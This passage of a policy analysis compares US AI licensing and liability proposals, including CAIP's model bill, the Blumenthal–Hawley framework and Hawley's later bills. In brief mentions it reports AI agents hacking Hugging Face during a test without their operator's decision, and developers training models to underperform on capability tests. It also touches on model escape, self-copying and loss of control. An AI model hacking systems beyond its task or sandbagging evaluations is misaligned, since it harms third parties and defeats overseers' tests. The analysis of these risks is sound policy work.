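Hawley's later bill, the U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act* (2025), would have given victims a new claim and would have treated every AI system as a product, regardless of how much compute its developer had used. He introduced it in September 2025 with the Democrat Dick Durbin. In a press release from his office, *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims* (2025), he asked why parents can sue the maker of a defective toy car but not the maker of a harmful AI.

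Victims could win by proving careless design or inadequate warnings. They could also claim that the system was defective and unreasonably dangerous, even in foreseeable misuse, in which case the developer could be liable however careful it had been. This is strict product liability, which would require victims to prove a defect, whereas the Future of Life Institute had wanted proof of harm to be enough.

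The bill defines a system's design to include "unexpected skills or behaviors", which partly covers harm the developer did not foresee. But someone claiming careless design would normally have to show that a reasonable alternative design would have been safer. For a neural network, this would probably require expensive expert evidence about different training or safeguards, although a court could sometimes infer a defect from the accident itself.

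The bill would do less for the water companies than CAIP's rule. Under the bill, a person who causes harm by deliberately misusing a system is liable in the same way as a developer. If both contributed to the harm, each is jointly and severally liable only "for the portion of harm caused by that person's conduct". A court would probably read this as separate shares, so the developer would pay $100 million and the water companies would lose nearly all of the rest. The sponsors' summary, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*, mentions joint and several liability but not the limit. When it is the developer that cannot pay, the company that deployed the system may have to pay instead.

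For open-weight models, developers would not pay for harm caused solely by a substantial modification that they neither authorised nor reasonably anticipated. But people routinely strip the safeguards from such models, so a developer might struggle to claim that it had not expected this. The bill would also void contract terms that unreasonably limit liability. This could matter to businesses that buy AI services, since Dickinson Wright reported that one large AI provider's terms make customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes.

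The Senate sent the bill to its Judiciary Committee, and PolicySoup's bill-tracking page, *AI LEAD Act*, records no progress since. A similar bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Design Requirements Act* (2026), appeared in the state's Senate in February.

### Liability for hacking by AI agents

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test. OpenAI was running the agents itself, so there was no user to blame who couldn't pay damages. But Dickinson Wright pointed out that hacking laws generally require intent or knowledge, which is hard to prove against a company that did not know what its agents were doing.

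Hawley outlined a response in a *Washington Post* article on 29 September and at a Senate hearing the next day. *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident* (Krishnan, 2026) described him as pushing for strict liability. But according to MeriTalk, a technology news site, his article proposed making companies liable when they design agents "in a reckless fashion". Recklessness usually means ignoring a known danger, so it is harder to prove than negligence and much harder to prove than what the 2023 proposals required.

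The AI Agent Accountability Act, which Hawley and the Democrat Chris Murphy announced on 1 October, sets a lower bar for developer liability. MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking* reported that developers would face civil and criminal liability if they knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack and failed to put reasonable safeguards in place. Operators would be liable if they knowingly ran an agent that recklessly caused hacking damage. The "reason to know" standard reduces the incentive to avoid testing, because a developer could not use its choice not to look as a defence. The water companies might also benefit if the coding assistant counted as an agent, but victims of a pandemic would not.

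RedState's *Chinese Hackers Pose As Former White House Official to Target AI Experts* (2026), an article on a conservative opinion site, compared the plan to making car manufacturers pay for robberies in which their cars were used as getaway vehicles, and warned that heavy liability would slow American companies in their race with China. The comparison has some force when a criminal misuses a model, but it does not fit the Hugging Face attack, which no criminal directed.

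*Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reported on 7 October that Lori Trahan, a House Democrat, had drafted a CLAIM Act to make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026), a Reuters report carried in Ya Libnan, said Senate negotiators had been discussing a "duty of care" under which the commerce secretary would check compliance by demanding proof of reasonable precautions and sending in auditors. CAIP's duty of care instead depended on victims going to court after the harm.

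Congress had not passed the Hawley–Murphy bill when Dickinson Wright described it on 9 November 2026. Democrats won both chambers in that month's elections and were preparing bills that included company liability, according to EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026). President Trump, who has repeatedly rejected new AI regulation, could veto them. Any bill the old Congress does not pass lapses in January 2027, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

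## What did a complete licensing bill look like?

The Center for AI Policy (CAIP) was the only main proposer to draft its licensing plan as a statute. In the summer of 2023 it announced which models it wanted to cover, debated critics in public and revised some of its positions. In April 2024 it released a full model bill that would have created a new agency and four kinds of permit, and that included prison terms.

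### Any one of four triggers

The federal authority that CAIP proposed at its launch would have treated a model as frontier AI if it met any one of four conditions:

- a score of 70 per cent on MMLU, a test of nearly 16,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects;
- a number of parameters above a limit, which the discussion under CAIP's launch post puts at 70 or 80 billion;
- a training cost above a limit, apparently about $10 million;
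- training on at least one trillion tokens.

Having several triggers made the rule harder to evade. A developer who found a cheap way to train a model would stay under the cost limit, but the model might still score above 70 per cent. It also meant that the loosest trigger, which in 2023 was the token count, determined how many people the authority would regulate.

### The dispute over Llama 2

CAIP had said that its proposals would not impede the vast majority of AI developers. Critics on LessWrong replied that nearly every language model from the previous six months had been trained on at least a trillion tokens, and they named seven model families, including Llama, Falcon and the coding model StarCoder.

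The number of tokens a model is trained on is a poor measure of its power. The smallest Llama 2, with 7 billion parameters, was trained on the same 2 trillion tokens as the largest. By the formula for training compute, it took about 8.4 × 10^22 FLOP, or 1/250 of the estimate for GPT-4, yet CAIP's definition covered it. One critic overstated the case by claiming that the image generator Stable Diffusion was within a factor of ten of the limit. By the critic's own figures, it was trained on two billion captions of just under 20 tokens each, or about 40 billion tokens, which is 1/25 of the limit.

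Thomas Larsen, then CAIP's executive director, said CAIP set the MMLU threshold at 70 per cent because Llama 2, the best open-weight model at the time, scored 68.9. He thought regulating anything weaker was pointless, since anyone who wanted such a model could use Llama 2 instead. But a critic pointed out that people had already adapted Llama 2 into dozens of versions that scored over 70, so a hobbyist with a modest budget could have become a frontier developer under the definition. Another objected that 70 per cent was roughly the level of ChatGPT's free model, which was nowhere near causing a catastrophe.

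Larsen agreed that probably no existing model could cause one. He said the definition described which models the authority would have legal power over, and that the authority would not restrict all of them. Like Anderljung and colleagues, he accepted that a definition applied before training had to include some harmless models.

He still made concessions, dropping the token trigger and promising to exempt open-weight models already in circulation. CAIP would move to a tiered system in which developers in the lower tiers would only have to report, and harmless models that met the definition would get a fast track. He also changed the claim about who would be affected to "a few technical labs" and people working with their models. Critics replied that the second group was very large, since users had downloaded the most popular Llama 2 files more than 500,000 times.

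The best argument against a wide definition came from a commenter called 1a3orn, who said that an agency with power over thousands of models would either examine each one and become so unpopular that politicians abolished it, or approve nearly everything without looking. Another critic had found 3,276 models on Hugging Face with "Llama-2" in their names or descriptions. One official spending a working day on each would need about 13 years. Larsen's fast track would shorten this, although somebody would still have to check that each model on it qualified.

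Some thought that licensing could make AI more dangerous. If language models turned out to be among the safer ways of building AI agents, restricting them might lead developers to use riskier designs. A defender of the proposal answered that other kinds of agents would probably need a licence too. That depends on what triggers the licence requirement, since an MMLU score or a token count would miss an agent that had learned mainly by trial and error.

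### What an applicant would have had to show

CAIP's October 2023 brief supporting the Blumenthal–Hawley framework described what a licensing office should examine. It kept the principle that crossing any one of several thresholds would be enough, but proposed that officials adjust the thresholds as algorithms improved.

An applicant would have to describe the engineering techniques that kept its model safe, how well they worked and where they fell short. It would have to say which information and parts of the model it meant to share, with whom, and how it would prevent anyone else from getting access. It would also have to report how capable the model was at tasks such as writing malware, designing biological weapons, copying itself and deceiving people, and how far its developer could control it. Systems for fraud detection, demand forecasting and self-driving vehicles would go through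 the fast track.

CAIP also wanted a registry of high-performance AI chips. Buyers and sellers would report each change of ownership, so that the government knew who could train a powerful model. Tracking individual chips was practical because the best ones sold for tens of thousands of dollars each and large companies bought them by the thousand. Because the registry would list only owners, a start-up that rented 16,000 chips from a cloud company would not appear in it. Egan and Heim's customer checks would have filled that gap.

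### Four tiers of concern

CAIP posted a first version of its bill on 11 March 2024, on a page titled *Responsible Advanced AI Act* (2024), as a companion to an action plan by the consultancy Gladstone AI. It launched the bill publicly on 9 April. According to CAIP's *Release* (2024), the bill's full name was the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024, and it would create a Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Administration.

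The president would appoint the agency's head, subject to Senate confirmation. Senior staff could not own AI shares or have worked at a frontier company in the previous three years, and could not lobby for three years after leaving. To attract experts, the agency could pay many of them 150 per cent of normal government salaries. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2024) went through the bill section by section in *RTFB* and found the tiers that Larsen had promised.

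| Tier | Which systems | What the developer must do |
|---|---|---|
| 1: low concern | No abilities likely to pose major security risks; at first, anything under 10^24 FLOP in its final training run | Nothing |
| 2: medium concern | A small chance of gaining such an ability; at first, anything from 10^24 FLOP that is not in a higher tier | Register the training plan; test every month; stop and report if the system scores 80 per cent on any listed benchmark |
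| 3: high concern | At least one ability that could pose major security risks, or abilities at or very near the frontier | Get permits |
| 4: extremely high concern | The agency would write the definition within 12 months | The agency would write the deployment rules within 30 months |

Miotti had wanted to ban training above 10^24 FLOP, but in CAIP's bill the same threshold triggered only registration and monthly tests. The bill thus used compute as a filter, which Heim and Koessler thought was the best use of it. Mowshowitz still thought the threshold was too low. At Heim and Koessler's prices, a run of that size cost about $700,000.

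The frontier clause in Tier 3 partly solved the problem of cheaper training by requiring permits for any model as good as the leading ones, however little compute its developer had used. But the step from Tier 2 to Tier 3 relied partly on test scores, and a developer could train a model to do badly on the tests. The bill made this only a misdemeanour, with up to about a year in prison. Mowshowitz thought it should be a felony, which seems right, because the monthly tests are useless if a company can fake them with so little penalty.

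### Four permits

A company that wanted to build a Tier 3 model, keep it and sell it would need a separate permit for each step.

| Permit | What it covers | What officials would consider |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | One particular collection of chips | Checks on customers, cybersecurity, protection from theft |
| Training | One system, with its features declared in advance | The most capable model intended and why it would be safe; predictions of how its abilities would develop; a plan to halt if they proved wrong; limits on compute and time; protection against the model escaping |
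| Model weights | One set of trained parameters | Who the customers are, protection from theft, whether others with access have permits, how dangerous the parameters are |
| Deployment | One final version, for a particular set of users | Evidence that the system does what people intend; tracing and shutting it down; the danger that it could spread by itself, improve AI or help with weapons |

Applicants would have to reapply if the chips, the model or the users changed substantially. Officials could also demand outside audits, limits on use or insurance. Specialised systems, such as those for weather forecasting and fraud detection, would have a fast-track form of less than two pages. The bill also put image generators and search engines on the fast-track list, but Mowshowitz doubted that these were always harmless. He wanted the decision to depend on what a system could do, regardless of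 how its owner used it.

Three judges, chosen at random and helped by private technical experts, would decide each application within 60 days. If they refused it, the company could appeal to a board and then to a court. Four consecutive applications would take eight months if every panel used its full time, although a company could presumably submit some together. The bill allowed for the possibility that the agency would be too busy to meet the deadline.

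Knowingly training a model after a refusal, breaking the conditions of a permit or lying in an application would be a felony, with a sentence of 10 to 25 years. Using or improving a frontier model without ever applying would be a misdemeanour. Mowshowitz saw that this gave reckless companies a reason not to apply, since they would risk much less that way than by applying and ignoring the answer.

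### Llama 3 and GPT-6 Astra

Llama 2 70B, the model at the centre of the 2023 dispute, was just under 10^24 FLOP by the formula and would have been in Tier 1. Meta released its successor, Llama 3, nine days after CAIP launched the bill. The larger version had 70 billion parameters and had learned from about 15 trillion tokens:

6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP

The bill would have exempted existing systems. If it had been law before Meta began training Llama 3, the 8-billion-parameter version, which took about 7 × 10^23 FLOP, would have faced no requirements. The 70-billion-parameter version would have been in Tier 2, so Meta would have had to declare the model's maximum compute and purpose and the location of the data centre, and then test the model every month.

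Meta reported that this model scored 79.5 per cent on MMLU after pre-training and 82 per cent after being adapted for conversation. If MMLU was one of the listed benchmarks, Meta could have finished pre-training half a point under the limit, then crossed it while adapting the model, and would have had to stop and apply for permits.

It would then have had trouble publishing the parameters. Possessing them would itself have required a permit, so everyone who downloaded them would apparently have needed one. By Mowshowitz's count, an open-weight model would also fail five of the eight deployment criteria, such as being able to trace and shut down every copy. The bill required officials to weigh the benefits of openness and not to refuse any application automatically, but Mowshowitz did not see how they could approve such a release without ignoring their own criteria.

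OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, is an easier case. OpenAI said it was the company's first model to reach the "critical" level for cybersecurity risk in its own safety framework, which would put it in at least Tier 3 whatever its training compute. OpenAI began with a limited group of organisations and planned to open the model to paying ChatGPT users within days. Unless OpenAI had obtained permission for everyone at the start, the bill could have required a new deployment permit for this expansion, and the judges could have taken 60 days to decide.

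Astra might also have belonged in Tier 4. When it set that tier's requirements, the agency was to consider whether a system came with mathematical proof that it would do what people intended, and whether it was inherently unable to help with weapons of mass destruction, copy itself, or speed up science enough to threaten national security. Mowshowitz thought no very powerful system could pass, so Tier 4 would amount to a ban until someone invented better methods.

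But the bill gave the agency 30 months to write the deployment rules. If Congress had passed it on the day CAIP launched it, the deadline would have fallen on 9 October 2026, about five weeks after OpenAI began releasing Astra. Officials could have finished early or used the Tier 3 permits in the meantime, but the strictest part of the most detailed licensing bill might still have come too late for a model its drafters would have wanted it to cover.

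### How much discretion?

Mowshowitz supported most of the bill's main ideas, but his main concern was that it left too much to the agency. Officials would score each application, but the bill did not say how many points a company needed, and one factor was the applicant's reputation. A company could spend a great deal on a model without knowing what would get it approved. Mowshowitz preferred more fixed requirements, but he acknowledged that a company determined to evade fixed rules will usually find a way around them, and he did not claim to have solved the problem.

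He relied on Google's Gemini chatbot to interpret parts of the text. One of its answers was that adding a button to a product might count as a new feature that needed another training permit. That is weak evidence of what the bill meant, but it suggests that the wording was loose.

Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, a think tank that favours new technology, called the bill the most authoritarian piece of technology legislation he had read. He pointed to the rule-making powers, which Mowshowitz had at first skipped. Congress can overturn a federal agency's rule by passing a resolution, and the agency may not then issue substantially the same rule. Under CAIP's bill, a rule would count as different if one important threshold or penalty changed by 20 per cent. If Congress struck down a threshold of 10^24 FLOP, the agency could reissue it at 8 × 10^23, which is stricter.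 Congress would then have to pass another resolution, which the president could veto. Mowshowitz agreed with Chilson on this point and wanted to remove the provision.

Another critic, Will Duffield of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called the bill an unconstitutional "prior restraint", a rule that stops speech before it happens. Mowshowitz dismissed this as the sort of thing Cato always says, which does not answer the objection. Federal appeals courts have held that computer code can be protected speech, but they have allowed rules aimed at what the code does. CAIP's permits dealt with what models can do, so they had a reasonable chance of surviving a challenge, but no court had decided such a case.

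Matt Mittelsteadt, another critic, objected to a clause under which judges were to rewrite any unconstitutional part of the law to reduce risk as far as the Constitution allowed. Mowshowitz thought the clause sensible. American courts usually strike out or narrow an invalid provision and leave Congress to write a new one, so the clause might have made little difference.

The bill's most drastic part was its emergency powers, which let the president declare an AI emergency for up to a year without Congress's approval. The government could then suspend permits, halt work on frontier models, seize their parameters, restrict access to chips or order a general moratorium. Mowshowitz disliked emergency powers but thought that a president who believed an AI system was about to cause a disaster would act even without a law, so it was better to have one. That argument is persuasive for stopping one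 dangerous system, but it does not justify a year-long moratorium on all developers without the approval of Congress, which can meet within days.

Jules Robins, the only other person who answered Mowshowitz's request for readers, had the opposite worry, that some of the checks on senior officials' power might stop them from acting. Robins would have been delighted to see such a law but thought it depended on those officials believing in its purpose. A political adviser whom Mowshowitz consulted privately called the bill a very good first version. The adviser's main criticism was that it created a new agency, when an existing department would already have staff, offices and enforcement experience.

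A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *RTFB on the New Proposed CAIP AI Bill* complained that the bill treated America as the only country able to build advanced AI. The commenter admitted to not having read it, but the concern was fair. A permit system could keep a foreign company from selling its model to Americans, yet the deployment criteria did little about what the company built in its own country.

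### No sponsor, and then no money

The bill needed a member of Congress to introduce it, but *Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), a LessWrong post of 10 April, quoted a Politico report that it had no sponsors so far. By July CAIP was asking for less. *CAIP Proposes 2024 AI Action Plan* (2024) acknowledged that major laws were hard to pass in an election year, and proposed cybersecurity standards, emergency planning and whistleblower protections.

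At the end of April 2025, CAIP (2025) published a revised model bill, the Responsible AI Act of 2025, that still required permits but exempted any developer spending less than $1 billion on training. The 2024 version's monthly testing requirement had started at a training run costing under $1 million. The first figure is a company's spending and the second is the cost of a single run, but the change would have exempted almost every small developer, and probably also DeepSeek, which had trained V3 so cheaply. Private auditors would now examine a frontier model before its developer could get a deployment permit, and the new agency would review their work. In an emergency, the government would have to compensate innocent parties.

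In *Model Legislation* (2025), CAIP conceded that the bill was ambitious compared with anything Congress was discussing, but called it something like "the minimum set of policies" that would give humanity a reasonable chance of survival. It offered to help any office that wanted to split the bill up, and did not insist on being credited.

By then CAIP was running out of money. Jason Green-Lowe, the lawyer who had succeeded Larsen as director, appealed for donations on the Effective Altruism Forum, writing that CAIP would have to close unless it found new funding within 30 days. The group announced in its closing newsletter, *AI Policy Weekly #77*, that two years of work were ending for lack of funding. In its last normal week, a staff member had finished estimating what the bill would cost the government and companies.

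CAIP said it had stopped most of its work as of June 2025 and laid off most of its staff. To restart, it would need about $150,000 a month for at least six months, or $900,000. In August 2026 its website still offered a network for young AI safety advocates and confidential comments on other people's bills.

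## How much of this appears in the Blumenthal–Hawley framework?

CAIP's bill had no sponsor when the group released it in April 2024, but two senators had backed licensing seven months earlier. Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, led the Senate Judiciary Committee's subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law. They announced their "Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act" on 8 September 2023, according to Inside Privacy (2023), a law firm's blog. Blumenthal hoped to have a detailed bill ready by the end of the year.

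### What the senators wrote

The text that Senator Blumenthal's office released is about 500 words long. Its five pillars are licensing, legal accountability, national security, transparency, and protection of consumers and children.

Under the licensing pillar, companies developing "sophisticated general-purpose A.I. models (e.g., GPT-4)" or models for high-risk situations, such as facial recognition, would have to register with an independent oversight body. To get a licence, they would have to provide information about their models and run programmes for risk management, pre-deployment testing, data governance and reporting harmful incidents. The oversight body could audit applicants, and would report on technical progress in AI and its effects on jobs. Strong conflict-of-interest rules would apply to its staff. The senators also wanted Congress to consider letting the states enforce the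 law.

This leaves open what a company would need a licence to do. Testing has to come before deployment, which suggests a licence to release models, but CAIP took the senators to mean that companies would need one to develop such models. The body would audit "companies seeking licenses", so the licence might belong to the company rather than to each model. In that case OpenAI could have kept a single licence from GPT-4 to GPT-6 Astra as long as it kept its programmes running, whereas CAIP's bill would have required a new application for each model.

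Including facial recognition makes the scheme much broader, because a company selling a small face-matching program to the police would need a licence however little compute it used. Anderljung and colleagues left specialised systems out of their proposal, though the Future of Life Institute's certificates would have covered systems likely to affect people's rights.

The senators wanted AI companies to be liable for breaching privacy, violating civil rights or causing other "cognizable" harm, meaning harm that a court will recognise. Both the oversight body and the people harmed could bring cases. Congress would also make clear that Section 230 does not apply to AI, as the senators' own bill of that June would have done, and would directly ban sexual deepfakes of real people, AI-generated child abuse material and election interference. The senators did not say whether a victim would have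 to prove carelessness, so the water companies in the earlier example could have sued the developer but might still have lost.

To protect national security, the framework proposes export controls, sanctions and other restrictions on sending advanced models, chips and related equipment to China, Russia, other adversaries and countries that commit gross human rights abuses. The government had already restricted chip exports in October 2022, so the larger change was adding models. Publishing a model's parameters also makes them available in China, so a strict rule could stop the release of advanced open-weight models. The senators did not mention such models, although they had written to Meta about the LLaMA leak.

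The transparency pillar would require developers to tell users and business customers about a model's training data, limitations, accuracy and safety, and to give independent researchers the data they need to evaluate it. Anthropic had left training data off its list of what developers should report. People would have a right to know when they were dealing with an AI, and deepfakes would carry a watermark or other technical disclosure. The oversight body would run a public database of models and serious incidents, whereas Hadfield and colleagues had wanted a register that only governments could see.

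The last pillar would require "safety brakes" on AI in high-risk or consequential situations. The senators' examples were telling people when AI helps to make a decision about them and letting a human review it, rather than ways of stopping a machine. The pillar would also give consumers control over how AI systems use their personal data and strictly limit generative AI involving children.

### The framework beside the advocates' designs

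| Element | What advocates and researchers proposed | What the framework contains | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence | CAIP: frontier development. Future of Life Institute, from September: large training runs. Anderljung and colleagues: possibly release, perhaps training | Licences for developers of models like GPT-4 and of high-risk models | Matches, but vaguer about what needs permission |
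| Register | Bengio and colleagues: registration of models. Hadfield and colleagues: a confidential government register | Registration with the oversight body, and a public database | Matches, and more open |
| Compute trigger | Miotti: 10^24 FLOP. Anderljung and colleagues: perhaps 10^26 | None | Missing |
| Chip monitoring | Future of Life Institute: checks on big buyers, and chips that alert regulators. Center for AI Policy: a registry of chip owners | None inside the United States | Missing |
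| Liability | Future of Life Institute: strict liability. Center for AI Policy: strict above $100 million of damage, with joint and several liability | Cases brought by officials or victims, with no standard of fault | Vaguer |
| Incident reports | Bengio and colleagues: reports to government | A condition of the licence, with serious incidents in the public database | Matches |
| Limits on exports | Egan and Heim: licences for selling large amounts of compute to blacklisted foreign organisations | Limits on models, chips and equipment for adversaries and gross abusers of human rights | Broader |

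The framework gives no figure for compute, parameters, cost or number of users. GPT-4 is the only model it names. Anderljung and colleagues had suggested a possible exemption below 10^26 FLOP, which by Epoch's estimate would have exempted GPT-4. The senators evidently wanted to cover models below that threshold, but their text left it unclear whether Llama 2 would have needed a licence.

The licence conditions also do not mention protecting a model from theft, which Anderljung and colleagues had made a main condition of any training licence. A larger difference is that the senators named privacy breaches, deepfakes, election interference and lost jobs as harms, but not engineered pandemics or AI that escapes human control, the dangers most of the advocates had designed their licences to address.

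### The hearing of 12 September 2023

Four days after the announcement, the subcommittee heard three witnesses on the framework. The official record, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2025), shows Blumenthal inviting criticism and saying that he and Hawley had "no pride of authorship". He told colleagues who thought existing laws were enough that rules for airlines and drugs had not removed the need for rules on medical devices. Hawley said Congress had in effect handed social media to the world's largest companies and should not do the same with AI.

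Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, was the most enthusiastic witness. "Let's require licenses for advanced AI models and uses in high-risk scenarios," he said, which is close to the framework's division between models and uses. He wanted an independent agency to issue the licenses. His safety brake was closer to the ordinary meaning of the term, something like a household circuit breaker that could stop an AI controlling the electrical grid or the water supply. He also asked the senators to say more about AI's benefits.

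Microsoft's written testimony proposed "know the customer, cloud, and content" duties for companies in the AI supply chain, according to Crowell & Moring's *Oversight of AI* (2023), a law firm's summary of the hearing. These customer checks would have partly filled the gap on monitoring compute. Microsoft rents out computing power, so it was volunteering to do some of the work itself, though it could easily afford to.

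William Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, was more guarded. He accepted that AI services in high-risk sectors could face stricter licensing and certification "when necessary", and said regulators already covered many uses. He called uncontrollable artificial general intelligence "science fiction, not reality", saying people would always decide how much power to give an AI model. He told the senators that no country or company "controls a chokepoint to AI development", since developers abroad had alternatives to American chips and much AI software was already public.

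Nvidia had an obvious interest in that last claim, because export controls on its chips make sense only if the chips are hard to replace. The export licences of 2022 were based on the opposite view, and DeepSeek later trained V3 on Nvidia chips. Later events also weakened the argument about control. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face without OpenAI having decided to let them. They were not artificial general intelligence of the kind Dally had in mind, but the attack shows that a company can lose control of a system without first choosing to give it power. According to Crowell & Moring's summary, Dally also said that future frontier models may have "unexpected, difficult-to-detect new capabilities" and that companies should not release them until they are safe. Anderljung and colleagues had based much of their case for licensing on the same premise.

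Woodrow Hartzog, a law professor at Boston University, thought the senators were asking for too little. He described audits, assessments, certifications and controls after deployment as "half-measures" that give lawmakers "the illusion that we've done enough". He did not oppose these measures, but he wanted Congress to accept that AI systems are not neutral, limit abuses of power directly and stop treating the technology as inevitable. He said lawmakers who go straight to guardrails fail to ask "whether particular AI systems should exist at all".

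Under the framework, for example, a company with good paperwork could get a licence to sell facial recognition, which Hartzog had argued for years that governments should ban. Miotti also wanted to prohibit what others wanted to license, but his reason was the risk of extinction, whereas Hartzog was concerned about the power that AI gives companies and governments over people now.

### Responses from CAIP and CSET

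The Center for AI Policy published its response in October and endorsed five elements. Licences, required safety practices and monitoring of AI's progress came from the licensing pillar, and the other two were liability and controls on the spread of advanced models. The response left out the transparency pillar and the protections for consumers and children. Besides the thresholds, the chip registry and the stricter liability, it suggested that licensing officials borrow security questions from the senators' letter to Meta. It also asked for more money for the Commerce Department bureau that enforces chip controls, and for an international forum led by the United States. It ended by urging Congress to pass the framework into law, although no bill yet existed.

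CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, was more cautious. Its executive director had told a House committee in June that the country might need a new organisation to license AI software. In its response, CSET said the government must first define the safety, responsibility and harm that it wants licensed companies to address. It suggested starting with the AI Incident Database, a catalogue of AI failures that it works on. It also wanted export controls paired with skilled immigration and better science education, so that the United States would "run faster" as well as slow its rivals.

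Most of CSET's response describes its own research, so it is weak evidence of support for the senators' plan. But its point about definitions is good, because the framework does not define "high-risk" or "adverse incident", and an official cannot refuse a licence without written criteria.

### Where the licensing idea came from

Senators had been hearing about licences for six months by the time of the framework. On 8 March 2023 Jason Matheny, president of the research organisation RAND, called for an AI licensing regime in testimony to the Senate Homeland Security Committee. In his summary of that testimony, *Challenges to U.S. National Security and Competitiveness Posed by AI*, Matheny (2023) argues that the problem was especially hard for government because companies that often work outside the national security system were driving the technology, and most of the people able to assess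 it worked in the private sector. He testified five weeks before the Future of Life Institute published its policy paper and four months before *Frontier AI Regulation*. Blumenthal and Hawley both belonged to the committee, though that does not show that either took the idea from him.

Sam Altman recommended licences to Blumenthal's subcommittee in May. In June, Axios' *Senator Hawley enters the AI chat* (2023) described proposals from Hawley that included a right to sue, consent rules for personal data and age limits, all of which resemble parts of the later framework. On 25 July, Blumenthal listed a licensing regime among the standards he thought both parties could support, according to Tech Policy Press' *Senate Hearing on Principles for AI Regulation*. Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell testified that day and published their own call for licensing powers in October.

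The AI safety advocates therefore had some access to the senators, but so did the companies. The routes also partly overlapped, since Matheny had worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, an early centre of research on extinction risks, and had founded CSET.

The overlap in content does not settle whether the framework borrowed from AI safety advocates. Licences, registers and accident reports are standard in aviation, medicine and banking, and any lawyer drafting an AI law might begin with them. Compute thresholds and chip registries were much more distinctive of the safety researchers' work, so they would be better evidence of borrowing. The framework has neither, though the senators may have left them out as too technical for a short outline. One would expect about this much overlap even if the advocates had never written to the senators.

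### The evaluation bill of 2025

Blumenthal had hoped for a comprehensive bill by the end of 2023, but none appeared, and the senators worked on the pieces separately. In 2025 they introduced a bill to let people sue companies that train AI on their data or creative work without permission. In spring 2026 the Judiciary Committee unanimously approved another of their bills, which would keep AI companions away from children.

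The bill closest to the licensing pillar is S. 2938, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), which Hawley introduced with Blumenthal on 29 September 2025. It would give the secretary of energy 90 days to set up a programme for testing advanced AI. The Energy Department is a reasonable choice, since it runs the laboratories that design nuclear weapons and has staff used to classified work. But the bill provides no new money, as Chemical Facility Security News, a blog that follows security legislation, pointed out in its *Review* (2025).

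Unlike the framework, the bill sets a compute threshold. It covers any system trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, so it would exempt GPT-4, the only model the 2023 framework named. GPT-5 would probably be exempt too, since Epoch thinks OpenAI used less compute on it than on GPT-4.5, which was also below the threshold. Epoch estimates that only a few models, including xAI's Grok-3 and Grok 4, were above the threshold when Hawley introduced the bill.

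The secretary could propose a new definition, but it would take effect only if Congress enacted a resolution approving it. Under CAIP's 2024 bill, by contrast, thresholds would have stood unless Congress overturned them. At the pace of recent Congresses, the figure in S. 2938 would rarely change, and far less often than Heim and Koessler wanted.

A developer above the threshold would have to take part in the programme and, on request, hand over the model's code, training data and parameters, and details of how it works. This is much more than Hadfield and colleagues wanted from a register, which would have left the files with developers. The government would then hold copies of the country's most capable models, and would need better security than it had for its personnel records, which were stolen in a breach disclosed in 2015.

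Government testers would try to break through each model's safeguards at least as skilfully as real attackers, and would estimate how likely it was to cause an "adverse AI incident". The developer would get a formal report. Anyone who released a model without taking part would pay at least $1 million a day in fines.

Unlike a licensing office, the secretary has no power under the bill to refuse a release because a model did badly in the tests. OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra "critical" for cybersecurity risk. If the department's testers had agreed, they would have written a report and recommended safeguards, but OpenAI could still have released the model. Under CAIP's bill, three judges could have turned the application down. The difference might be smaller in practice, because the bill does not say when a developer has finished taking part in the testing, so a secretary could delay a release by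 repeatedly asking for more material.

Some of the coverage missed this, including the headline of Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025). *Democrats and Republicans Both Want To Regulate AI* (2026), in the libertarian magazine Reason, went further and said that the department could nationalise a technology if it thought disasters likely enough. The bill mentions nationalisation only as one of the options that the department might work out for Congress in case superintelligence (AI that matches or exceeds people at most tasks and might escape their control) seemed likely to arrive. Chemical Facility Security News came closer, noting that the department would get no regulatory powers, but it called the compulsory disclosure and the fines a "de facto regulatory scheme" that was certain to grow into an active one.

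The bill would require the secretary to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight within 360 days, including recommended licensing requirements, certification procedures, and proposals for continuous monitoring of AI hardware and cloud computing. The plan would also have to allow for improvements in algorithms. The bill therefore includes several of the advocates' 2023 designs, but only as subjects for recommendations, and Congress would have to pass another law to adopt any of them. The testing programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. In 2023 the senators had wanted to require licences from the outset, but their bill two years later was closer to the position of GovAI and of Anderljung and colleagues, who wanted tests and standards first.

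The senators had moved closer to the advocates' view of the dangers. The bill lists loss of control, deception of a system's operators and use as a weapon by foreign adversaries, none of which the framework mentions. Some of the bill's definitions are too loose to be useful. A "loss-of-control scenario" includes any case in which a system "behaves contrary to its instruction", so a chatbot that exceeded its operator's 100-word limit would seem to qualify. A tester who applied that definition literally would report that every model is almost certain to cause an adverse incident.

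The bill's ban on deployment also doesn't cover internal use, the gap that led Anderljung and colleagues to suggest licensing training as well as release. The bill defines deployment as giving access to a system outside the developer's custody, so a company could run a powerful model internally without breaking the ban, even if it had refused to take part in the programme. It would still owe the daily fine for refusing.

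### The vote the senators sought

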